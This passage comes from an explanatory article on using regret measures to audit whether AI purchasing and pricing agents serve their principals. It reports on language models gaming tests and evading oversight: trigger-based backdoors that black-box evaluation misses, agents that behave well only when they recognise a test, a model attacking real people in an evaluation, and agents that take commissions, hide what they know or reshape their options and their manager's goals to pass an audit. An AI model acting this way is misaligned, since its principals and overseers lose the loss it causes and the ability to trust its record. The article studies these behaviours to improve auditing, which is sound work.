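| B pays more than 6 | B / B | 600 | 0 | 3 |
| C pays 2 to 8 | A / C | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| C pays 0.1 to 8, after improving its offer | A / C | 895 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

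Knowing the context helps only in the second row. It doesn't reveal the commission in the first row, which costs the company nothing, or make the near-tie in the last row look worse. An agent that favours C can't avoid detection by ignoring urgency, because B is better than C on both kinds of order.

The stricter test needs more data. With ten options and an exploration probability of 1%, the Freedman calculation required 8.5 million decisions. Measuring overall contextual regret requires about 16 million with two kinds of order and about 90 million with twelve. If the auditor also wants to test each kind of order separately, each kind needs its own long log.

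*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) discusses a version that could limit this problem, in which the context matters only through what some fixed policy would have suggested. For example, if the company has a written rule for choosing suppliers, the auditor could test replacements such as "whenever you chose B and the rule suggested A, choose A". With ten options, there are at most 100 combinations of choice and suggestion, however many kinds of order there are. The test will miss any loss that the written rule doesn't help to identify.

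The stricter standard is also harder for an honest agent to meet while it is learning. An agent can keep its contextual swap regret low by running a separate copy of Blum and Mansour's method for each kind of order, but each copy then learns from fewer orders. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, the refined guarantee rises from about 0.10 per round to about 0.35 when there are twelve equally common kinds of order. An auditor who divides the orders too finely would therefore need a very lenient threshold.

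The auditor should use only facts the agent had when it chose. It would be unfair to fail an agent for sending an order to B if the company marked it urgent a day later. The auditor also can't use facts that only the agent knew, such as a supplier's private warning about a delay. Collina and colleagues face the same limit, and for their guarantees they assume that the agent doesn't have much more information than the principal. An agent that reads thousands of emails and quotes for a company may often break that assumption. It can then hide what it knows by acting as if it didn't know it, much as a forecaster can merge two informative forecasts into one.

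### Misconduct in rare decisions

An agent that misbehaves in one decision out of 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to average regret on a scale from 0 to 1. That is one five-hundredth of a target of 0.05.

The loss may still be serious if the agent fails its principal only on the largest decisions. Suppose an agent buys 100,000 items for a company at $200 each and signs ten contracts at $1 million each. It handles the small orders perfectly but wastes 40% of the money spent on the contracts, which costs the company $4 million. If the auditor scores each decision by the share of its value that was lost and counts all decisions equally, average regret is only about 0.00004. If the auditor weights each decision by the money involved, average regret is about 0.13, which is above the limit of 0.1 for a pass.

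Weighting by stakes makes the result much less certain, though. The ten contracts make up a third of the total weight, and by a standard formula the weighted log is only about as informative as 90 equally weighted decisions. With so little data, estimates based on random choices would be too imprecise to use, and few companies would choose a million-dollar contract at random. It makes more sense to set the contracts aside and have someone compare each one with the other offers.

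Misconduct can also depend on something other than the stakes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely unless its input contains a hidden trigger. If the trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of independent test cases, an evaluator who wants to meet it at least once with probability $1-\eta$ needs about

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

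cases. For a trigger that appears once in 1,000 cases, a 95% chance of meeting it takes 2,996 cases. For one that appears once in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

An evaluator with too few cases can badly misjudge the risk in real use. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test cases but one in ten real decisions, and an unsafe model causes a loss of 1 each time the trigger appears. The average real loss is then 0.1 for the unsafe model and 0 for a safe one. Srivastava's lower bound implies that after 1,000 test cases, any method of estimating this loss has an expected error of at least 0.023 for one of the two models.

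Choosing test cases cleverly may not help. Srivastava constructs triggers for which $m$ test cases have at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of including one, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose later cases. A supplier could also, in principle, use cryptography to put a code in its quotes that the agent recognises but no evaluator could produce in a reasonable amount of time. Srivastava notes that these worst cases don't imply that typical models behave this way.

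Srivastava recommends monitoring models in real use, among other safeguards. A log of real decisions contains each trigger as often as it occurs, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger. But the auditor still has to recognise the misconduct. The numbers above are based on the assumption that an unsafe model's behaviour is unmistakable once the trigger appears, but one overpriced order among 10,000 could easily be an honest mistake.

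An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can examine the decisions that contain it separately. Suppose the log holds a million orders, and the agent wastes half the payoff on the 100 orders where a certain salesperson sent the quote. These orders add only 0.00005 to average regret across the log, but average regret among them is 0.5. If the agent explores each alternative with 1% probability, it would have picked any given one at random only about once in those 100 orders, so this check is practical only if the log records what the other suppliers offered.

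The auditor also has to choose which groups to check. An auditor who checks a thousand groups with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each should expect about 50 false alarms. Dividing the chance of error among the groups solves this, but the auditor then needs stronger evidence in each group.

### A clean run from an unreliable program

A regret test measures one run of decisions. If an agent secretly tosses a coin before its first order, the test can't show what it would have done after the other result. Suppose that after heads, the agent sends urgent orders to A and ordinary ones to B for as long as it works for the company, and its swap regret is zero. After tails, it sends the ordinary orders to C, at C's original offer, and its swap regret is 1. Replacing C with B would gain 1 point per order after tails and change nothing after heads, so the agent's expected regret before the toss is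 0.5.

An auditor who wanted to estimate this figure would have only one log. A method that worked for reliable programs would have to report 0 for the log after heads, because a program that always served the company would produce the same log. It would have to report 1 after tails for a similar reason, so it would never report 0.5. A longer log wouldn't help, because the agent never tosses the coin again. Random exploration wouldn't help either.

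*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that its audit judges what a seller did, not what its program might have done. Even if the regulator found out about the coin, a seller that happened to run the honest version would pass. This is reasonable for a regulator that wants to protect buyers from high prices, because the honest version did them no harm. It is less satisfactory for a company deciding whether to give the same program to another department, where the coin might land differently.

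The company can learn more by auditing several independent runs. If the program tosses a fair coin each time, the chance that five runs are all clean is about 3%. But if only one run in a hundred is bad, the company needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of including a bad one, and each run needs a log long enough to test. The runs are not independent if the program bases its decision on the date or the company's name instead of a coin, because every copy in the company would then behave well or badly together.

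### Why real decisions are harder to fake than staged ones

An agent that can recognise a test can pass it and still serve another end. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who tests an agent before deciding whether to deploy it. The agent may share the principal's aims or have opposed ones. If it can distinguish tests from real tasks, both kinds of agent behave well in the tests, so the principal can't use the results to tell them apart.

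The tests become useful if the agent can't tell them from real tasks and can't remember earlier rounds. To gain more from deployment, a misaligned agent must behave badly more often, which makes it less likely to be deployed. Suppose it gains 3 points from a bad action in a real task, loses 1 from a good action, and gets nothing if the principal doesn't deploy it. The principal runs ten tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. The agent's best plan is to behave well about 68% of the time, which gives it only a 2% chance of passing all ten. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly, even if the agent gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real.

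Current models seem to get many such clues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of how often the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A separate AI model judged this from readings of Mythos's internal activity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The post also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

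Real decisions have an advantage over staged tests because an agent can't gain from misconduct without making a bad choice in a real decision, and the log records that choice. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test will have low regret in staged tests and higher regret in real work, if the loss is large and frequent enough to measure. An agent that expects the auditor to check every real decision has to serve its principal in those decisions or exploit one of the gaps described above.

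Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

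A real log can contain choices that the agent made believing nothing was at stake. The principal still bears the loss, so these choices should count towards regret. They are weaker evidence of what the agent would do if it knew the situation was real, although Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

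Companies also use AI monitors, which review an agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A regret test doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so it would still work if that reasoning became misleading. But it can reveal a loss only after the agent has made enough decisions to measure it, whereas a monitor can stop a harmful action before the agent completes it.

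## Does the test still work when today's decision changes tomorrow's?

To calculate swap regret, an auditor changes some of the agent's choices and leaves the rest of the log as it was. This assumes that suppliers, rivals and customers would have behaved the same way if the agent had chosen differently. Hartline calls the standard model "stateless" because an action affects the payoff only in its own round. This assumption is reasonable for a firm that buys paper clips from a large online shop, but it can be badly wrong for one that orders from the same small workshop every week.

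### Cooperation that looks like a mistake

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about trust, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a purchasing agent and a workshop trade every week. The agent can pay promptly (cooperate) or late (defect), and the workshop can work carefully (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). The table shows what the agent's firm earns in a week.

| | Workshop cooperates | Workshop defects |
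|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The workshop plays *tit-for-tat*, which means that it cooperates in the first week and then copies what the agent did the week before.

An agent that always cooperates earns the firm 3 a week. Because the workshop cooperated every week, the auditor calculates that defecting would have earned 5 a week, so swap regret is 2 a week. But if the agent had defected every week, the workshop would have defected too from the second week, and the firm would have earned about 1 a week.

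An agent that always defects earns about 1 a week. From the second week on, the workshop defects too, so cooperating would have earned 0. This agent has no swap regret and passes the test, although it earns the firm a third of what the cooperative agent earns.

### Counting the other side's response

*Policy regret* is the payoff lost against another way of behaving, counting how others would have responded to it. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced it in 2012. If the payoff $u_t$ can depend on every choice up to decision $t$, then policy regret against the best fixed option is

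$$R_{\text{policy}}=\max_b\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(b,\dots,b)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]$$

The first term is what the agent would have earned at decision $t$ if it had chosen $b$ from the start. The table gives approximate weekly figures for a long series of dealings with the workshop.

| Agent | Earns | Swap regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternates | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
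| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No agent can do well on both measures here. Defecting yields at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the workshop does in a given week, so an agent with low swap regret must defect almost every time.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that even external regret can conflict with policy regret in this way. In one example, an agent that chose option A last round earns 0.75 for choosing A again or 1 for choosing option B, and an agent that chose B last round earns nothing either way. Always choosing A earns 0.75 per round and has no policy regret. Its external regret is 0.25 per round, because B would have earned 1 if the other side's moves had stayed the same. To avoid external regret, the agent must almost never choose A twice in a row, and it then earns at most 0.5 per round.

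The conflict disappears if both sides use "stable" learning algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if its choices change only slightly when the other side's last few moves change. Several common ones meet this condition. An ordinary regret test is therefore safer when the counterparty adapts slowly than when it retaliates at once.

Arora and colleagues also show that when neither player has policy regret, play approaches a *policy equilibrium*, in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed option, given how the other would respond. Policy equilibria include every coarse correlated equilibrium and some other outcomes, such as lasting cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. That cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium because either player would gain by defecting if the other kept cooperating. They compare play only with fixed options and leave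 open what a policy version of swap regret would look like.

Policy regret is the better measure of loyalty in such games, but it is harder to estimate from a log. If the agent always cooperated, the log would look the same whether the workshop was playing tit-for-tat or would have cooperated regardless. If the workshop was playing tit-for-tat, the agent did the best it could with a fixed option, but if the workshop would have cooperated regardless, the agent gave up 2 points a week. An agent that takes bribes from the workshop could therefore excuse its generosity by saying that the workshop would have retaliated.

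To check this excuse, the firm would have to vary the agent's behaviour for long enough to see how the workshop responds. An auditor could borrow a method that Arora and colleagues describe for learners, which holds one option for a block of rounds longer than the counterparty's memory. If the agent cooperated for ten weeks and then defected for ten, and the auditor ignored the first week of each block, the average payoffs would be 3 and 1. But the experiment costs the firm money, and it ends the relationship if the workshop never forgives a late payment.

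### Why a regulator and an owner disagree

Suppose the two parties are rival sellers and cooperating means charging a high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 5 once, but if the rival undercuts it in return, each soon earns 1 instead of 3. In research that Hartline reviews, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs with a one-round memory can learn to sustain high prices in much this way, without being programmed to.

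A competition regulator wants such a seller to fail, and Hartline presents the swap regret audit as a way to identify sellers that learn strategies like tit-for-tat. But in the same log, the program served the seller's owner well, earning 3 a round where a competitive one would have earned 1. It did this by anticipating how the rival would react, which is also why it fails the audit.

Courts have long struggled with this kind of foresight. Hartline and colleagues quote Judge Breyer, who asked in a 1988 case how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A swap regret audit comes close to imposing that requirement, because it scores every price as if the competitors' prices were fixed.

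A principal therefore can't use the regulator's test as is when counterparties react to the agent. If the agent is a seller that must also pass the regulator's audit, the principal should include that requirement in the assigned objective. Otherwise, an agent that earns less because it obeys the rule could look disloyal.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that the conflict remains even when sellers make no threats like the one in tit-for-tat. In the paper's basic model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price gets the sale. With 100 possible prices from 0.01 to 1, ordinary competition would push prices down to 0.02 or less.

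The first seller uses an algorithm with no swap regret. The second draws its price from the same probability distribution every round, whatever the first seller does, so it can't threaten or punish the first seller. It charges close to the maximum about 37% of the time and spreads the rest of its prices lower. The chance that it charges more than any given price $p$ in the relevant range is about $0.37/p$, so the first seller expects to earn about $p \times 0.37/p = 0.37$ at every such price. A small adjustment to the distribution makes 0.98 the first seller's best price, and it settles there.

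Each seller earns about 0.36 per round, and the buyer pays about 0.73 on average. These figures come from numerical calculations. The paper's general proof guarantees the second seller only about 1% of the maximum price, but the paper also proves that neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm.

The second seller would fail a swap regret audit. Its swap regret is about 0.6, because always charging just less than 0.98 would have earned it 0.97 a round against the first seller's logged prices. It could not actually have made that gain, since the first seller would soon have undercut any fixed price.

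In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts that this outcome is uncompetitive but denies that it is collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. On this view, only the second seller is behaving uncompetitively, and regulation has to curb planning over the whole repeated game. Hartline adds that a regulator may be unable to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that naively sets prices without optimising them, and should stop both. The second seller's owner would care about the difference, because a manipulating program is earning as much as it can, while a naive one may only be lucky.

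### Tasks in which each step changes the next

Even without a counterparty, an agent's choices can change its later opportunities. Spending a budget leaves less for next month, and a hasty change to a program makes the next change harder. The usual model of this is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, and that state and the agent's action together determine its payoff and the odds of each next state. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state.

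The game against tit-for-tat is a Markov decision process with two states, one for each move the agent could have made in the previous round. A coding agent might face the same payoffs. In tidy code, a quick patch earns 5 and a proper repair earns 3, while in untidy code they earn 1 and 0. A patch leaves the code untidy, and a repair leaves it tidy. An agent that always repairs would fail a swap regret test, and one that always patches would pass.

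The remedy is to compare whole *policies*, or rules for choosing an action in each state. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the weight on a payoff one step later. An agent's regret is the value of the best policy under consideration minus the value of its own.

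If $\gamma$ is 0.9, always repairing is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Patching once and then repairing at every later step is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. The patch gains 2 points in its own step but loses 0.7 overall once the auditor counts its effect on the next one. If $\gamma$ were below two-thirds, patching once would be worth more than always repairing. The principal therefore has to say how much the future matters, or an agent could defend almost any shortcut as a reasonable preference for quick results.

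### Why long sequences are hard to evaluate

An auditor can estimate another policy's value from a log by reweighting, much as for a single decision. The auditor weights each logged sequence of actions by its probability under the other policy divided by its probability under the agent's own. This weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step.

Suppose a log holds 10,000 tasks of 20 steps each. At every step, the agent takes its usual option 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time. The auditor wants to know how well a different fixed plan would have done, but only the tasks that followed that plan exactly provide evidence.

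| Steps at which the plan departs from the usual option | Weight on each matching task | Matching tasks expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 1,216 |
| 1 | 74 | 135 |
| 2 | 666 | 15 |
| 5 | 486,000 | 0.02 |

The log can support a rough judgement about changing one step, but not about a plan that differs at five.

A long sequence of decisions can also make the evidence look better than it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights is 2.8 for four steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. Yet the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because runs with enormous weights are so rare that none appeared in the sample. An auditor who calculated a margin of error from such a sample would be far too confident.

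The problem is worse for language models if the auditor treats every token, or word fragment, as a decision. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training these models, warns that small shifts in the probability of each token can let a few samples dominate the result. If another policy made each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight would be about 21,000. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) instead treats each turn of a conversation as one decision. This leaves far fewer factors to multiply, but the paper still reports high variance in long tasks.

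A record of states helps much more. Jiang and Xie consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state that never changes. Weighting whole sequences would require an enormous log, but an auditor could instead average the payoffs of each action. With more states, the auditor can estimate how often a policy would reach each one and what it would earn there. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) shows that when states and actions are few enough to list and the log is large, the squared error of such a method grows with the square of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

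The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that treating the whole history as the state always meets this condition but makes the estimate no more precise. Language-model agents often work from a long record of everything they have read and done, so two tasks may never pass through the same state. The auditor then needs a shorter description, such as the budget left and whether the tests pass, and has to hope that it omits nothing important.

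More logs from the same agent can't fill a gap if the agent never enters some states. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add a limited number of trials that deliberately visit these "audit blind spots". They choose the trials to reduce

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $d$ is how often the policy under evaluation would take action $a$ in state $s$, and $q$ is how often the combined data do. Suppose the policy would spend half its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the log. Then $\Psi$ is about 25. If trials in that situation made up a tenth of the data, it would fall to about 2.6, and the paper's upper limit on squared error would fall about tenfold. The method improved accuracy in two simulated environments and on real driving logs. It requires the auditor to know how the policy would act in every state, which is a strong requirement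 for an agent that the auditor can't run.

### Swapping whole plans

Policy values show how much an agent lost, but not whether an outsider could steer it. For a single decision with no private information, low swap regret protects against steering. Researchers have tried to extend this protection to *Bayesian games*, where players have private information, and to *extensive-form games*, where they move several times in sequence.

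In these games a player's choice is a complete plan, and the same log can be consistent with several mixtures of plans. Suppose an agent chose supplier A for half its urgent orders and half its ordinary ones, and B for the rest. It may have been switching between "always A" and "always B", or between "A if urgent, otherwise B" and "B if urgent, otherwise A". A rule such as "whenever your plan was always A, use another plan" would change its choices in the first case but not in the second.

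The strictest test makes the agent state its plan each time and compares that plan with every possible replacement. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee low regret of this kind in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the game and the precision required. An auditor who demanded such low regret in a large game could fail an honest agent that could not comply in time. An auditor can infer little about short tasks from the bound, because it becomes large only in very big games.

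*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more achievable standard called *profile swap regret*. The average record of both sides' play can be split into pairs of plans, one for each side, in many ways. Each split gives a figure for how much the agent would have gained by best responding to the other side's plan in every pair, and profile swap regret is the smallest of these figures. The paper proves that an algorithm with vanishing profile swap regret can't be steered, and that any algorithm with low external regret that can't be steered must have vanishing profile swap regret.

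Efficient algorithms can meet this standard, but unless P = NP, no efficient method can calculate profile swap regret from every log, even in Bayesian games. A vendor could therefore prove that its algorithm resists steering, but an auditor with only the log might be unable to check.

### An agent that shapes its own options

All these measures take the agent's options as given. In the first purchasing example, the agent sent ordinary orders to supplier C, although B was 2 points better, and its swap regret was 1 per order. Suppose the agent now lets the company's contract with B lapse and places the same orders as before. The company still earns 800 points per 100 orders, but swap regret falls to zero because only A and C are left, and C is the better of the two for ordinary orders.

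Letting the contract lapse was a decision, but the agent made it only once, and the log may record it only as a saved renewal fee. The agent could achieve the same result less visibly by sending B its requests too late for a good quote. B's offers would then be worse, so even a log with every supplier's quote would show no regret.

An auditor can check whether the agent's earlier decisions worsened its later options by comparing those options with the ones available to someone else. For example, a human buyer could ask suppliers that the agent didn't choose for quotes on 50 recent orders. The auditor can also score the log against the options the company had when the agent started work, though some suppliers may have closed or raised their prices for reasons unrelated to the agent.

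An agent can also change what its principal wants. Suppose it praises C's packaging in its weekly reports until the manager adds packaging quality to the assigned objective, which makes C the best supplier for ordinary orders. The agent then has no regret under an objective that the manager sincerely holds. Scoring the log under both the old and the new objective would show how much the verdict depends on the change, but not whether the manager learned something useful or just absorbed the agent's preference. Comparing managers who use different agents would be better evidence, especially if the company assigned the agents at random.

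### Which decisions can an auditor still test separately?

Many long tasks contain choices that recur often and barely affect later decisions. A travel agent program may spend an hour planning a trip, but its choice between two sellers of the same ticket affects almost nothing except the price. The same is true of a software agent's choice of search tool, if every tool leaves the code unchanged. An auditor can collect such choices from thousands of tasks and apply the ordinary test. This doesn't work for choices such as how to structure the software or what tone to take in a negotiation, because they affect everything that follows.

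If the log includes random choices, the auditor can check whether decisions are separate by comparing an option's payoff after different random choices in the previous step. In the game against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns 3 after cooperation and 0 after defection, so the dependence would be obvious within a few weeks. It would be much harder to detect with a supplier that slowly loses patience over a year.

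Sometimes the auditor can instead adjust each decision's payoff for its effect on later ones. Against tit-for-tat, a defection lowers a cooperative agent's payoff by 3 points the following week. If the auditor subtracts 3 from the payoff of every defection, swap regret becomes 0 for the agent that always cooperates, 0.5 for the one that alternates and 2 for the one that always defects, which matches their policy regret. A company could similarly reduce the payoff of each purchase to account for the budget it uses up. The principal, not the agent, should set these adjustments.

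The auditor can also treat a whole task as one decision. If a travel program picks one of four general plans at the start of each trip, and one customer's trip doesn't affect another's, the auditor can compare the plans by their final results. Each trip then needs only one weight, however many steps it contains. The test would show whether the program chose the right kind of plan, but it would miss a hotel the program picked halfway through to earn a commission.

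## What have regret measurements on language-model agents found?

Researchers have measured the regret of language models in repeated choices, games and simulated markets. Most of this work uses external regret, so it is better evidence of how well models learn from experience than of whom they serve.

### Learning from past results

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models on a series of choices between two options. Before each choice, the prompt listed each option's loss in every earlier round. The model then gave its probability of picking each option. The prompt asked the model to use this history but didn't explain how or mention regret.

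Regret is *sublinear* if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round falls towards zero. The models had sublinear regret in most tests, whether the costs were random or followed a trend, and in most of the games they played with each other. These games included six standard two-player games and 100 random games with three or four players. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard learning algorithms.

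Average regret fell more slowly in the longest runs, where the prompt gave only each option's total cost. Over 500 rounds with random costs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for one standard algorithm. At those rates, making a run ten times as long would cut average regret by about 29% for GPT-4o and 60% for the algorithm.

GPT-4 did badly in two tests with less predictable losses. In one, a low-loss option and a high-loss option swapped places every round, with some random variation in their losses. In the other, the researchers waited for GPT-4's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the option it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that put all its probability on one option each round would lose 10 every time, although sticking with the better option throughout would have lost at most 5 per round on average. The researchers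 found no reliable sign in either test that average regret was falling, even with the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

Park and colleagues noticed that the models tended to rely on the sum or average of past results and to add some randomness. Many algorithms with low external regret do the same, which may explain why the models did well. But relying on past averages makes mean-based learners easy to steer, and these models may share that weakness.

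The study also proposed a way to train models for low regret. The method generates random series of losses and penalises the model for its total regret, so unlike ordinary training, it doesn't need examples of the right choice. Small models trained this way had low regret in both tests that GPT-4 failed.

Park and Ozdaglar (2026) extend the method to swap regret in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*. They study a very small model with several "heads", parts that process the history in parallel. They prove that one possible setting of the model reproduces Blum and Mansour's method, with each head acting as one of the copies. If training reached this setting, it would stay there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would reach it. Because the model is simplified, the result doesn't establish the swap regret of any language model in use.

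### Settling on an option too early

A purchasing agent usually sees only the results of its own choices, so it has to try an option to learn about it. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested several models on problems of this kind with three and five options. Telling the models explicitly to explore lowered their regret, and GPT-4's was the lowest.

However, an agent can have low average regret and still have a serious weakness. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on similar problems over 300 rounds. The trained models had lower regret than the original model, but they more often permanently abandoned the best option.

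*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same tendency in agents that delegate work. In each of 30 runs, an agent had 50 chances to pass a task to one of two peers, one of which was better. The agents usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard learning algorithm tried both and then mostly used the better one.

This habit is a problem for an auditor because an agent that settled on supplier C after a few lucky orders could leave the same log as one that takes C's commission. Restarting the agent several times could help tell them apart, since the first agent should sometimes settle on B after early luck there, while the second would choose C every time.

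Some agents don't improve with experience. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested GPT-4o in 15 rounds of auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The average scaled gap between its bids and the optimal ones was 0.252 in both the first five rounds and the last five.

### Pricing against rivals

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put language models in a market where the seller with the lower price gets every sale. One version of the agent saw a summary of its past results and set new probabilities for each price every 25 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, it took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four learning algorithms.

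One of those four was a version of Blum and Mansour's method, which guarantees low swap regret in the long run. Such algorithms can need 100,000 to 10 million rounds to stabilize in this market when they learn only from their own profits. The guarantee gave little protection over 2,000 rounds because the language model adapted faster and undercut the algorithm.

Although the agent succeeded, its regret may not stay low against every opponent. Bichler and colleagues built a simple program that closely imitates the agent's pricing, and found that the program's regret would never shrink against some fixed sequences of rival prices.

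A second version saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high when they competed. In its written reasoning, this agent sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because it expected the rival to lower its prices in response. The lost sale would count as a mistake under external regret. Bichler and colleagues note that they don't measure policy regret.

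The information an agent receives can matter as much as the model. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history brought prices down more than any other single change that Bichler and colleagues tried. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had far higher regret with a summary than with the full history. An auditor should therefore test the agent as the principal uses it, because a good result for the same model in another system may not carry over.

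Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested 11 models as merchants that design and price products for 24 customers, in competition with three simpler programs. They used a stricter standard, comparing each offer with the most profitable one the merchant could have made if it had known the customer's preferences and the rivals' offers. Suppose a product costs the merchant $75 and the customer would buy it for up to $84. A merchant that charges $80 has a regret of $4, and one that charges $86 and loses the sale has a regret of $9.

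No model earned a third of the possible profit. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, at $2,976, while GPT-5.4 earned $266 without extended reasoning and $1,936 with a high level of it. More reasoning led to fewer lost sales but more underpricing. A simple learning algorithm that saw only whether its offers won earned $1,426, which was more than nine of the 21 model settings earned. Newer models may do better, but some regret is unavoidable on this measure because no merchant has all the information, so a high figure is not a sign of disloyalty.

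The table shows what each study used as its standard of comparison.

| Study | Standard of comparison | Type of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Best single option | External |
| *Exploration with Foundation Models* | Always choosing the best option | External |
| Bichler and colleagues | Best single price against the rival's actual prices | External |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Best offer in every round, with full information | Neither external nor swap |
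| Park and Ozdaglar | Best replacement rule | Swap, as a training goal only |

### When honesty is the principal's best policy

A principal must also decide how to describe its wishes to the agent. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) works out when an honest instruction is best.

Suppose the principal's true wishes are $\theta$, and the agent responds to an instruction $t$ with the action $\pi(t)$. Let $U(m\mid\theta)$ be the principal's expected payoff from action $m$. An action is *reachable* if some instruction would lead the agent to take it. Within-range regret is the gap between the best reachable action and the action that an honest instruction produces:

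$$W(\theta)=\max_{m\ \text{reachable}}U(m\mid\theta)-U(\pi(\theta)\mid\theta)$$

The most the principal could gain by misdescribing its wishes is

$$G(\theta)=\max_{t}\,U(\pi(t)\mid\theta)-U(\pi(\theta)\mid\theta)$$

These two quantities are always equal. The reachable actions are exactly those that some instruction produces, so the highest payoff over all instructions equals the highest payoff over all reachable actions. Both formulas subtract the payoff from an honest instruction. Honesty is therefore the principal's best policy exactly when within-range regret is zero.

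For example, suppose an advertiser values an ad slot at $200 and uses an agent that bids whatever value the advertiser reports. The only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $300.

If the winner pays its own bid, an honest report earns nothing, because the advertiser pays $200 for something worth $200. Reporting $100 wins a third of the time and gains $100 each time, an average of $33.33, so within-range regret is $33.33. If the winner instead pays the rival's bid, an honest report earns $66.67 on average and no other report does better, so within-range regret is zero and the same agent gives its principal no reason to lie.

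Dube's result generalises work by Kolumbus and Nisan, who found that users can gain by misreporting their values to bidding agents, even when the agents minimise regret on the values reported to them.

Within-range regret can't exceed the agent's regret against every possible action, because it covers only the reachable ones. In 60,000 random games that Dube generated, within-range regret was smaller in 58% of them and averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for regret against every possible action.

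### The limits of guardrails

A guardrail is a rule that changes or blocks some of an agent's actions, such as a spending limit. Dube considers three properties that a guardrail might have:

- It is *binding* if an honest instruction doesn't produce the principal's best reachable action.
- It is *truthful* if an honest instruction is still the principal's best choice.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some instruction still produces that best action.

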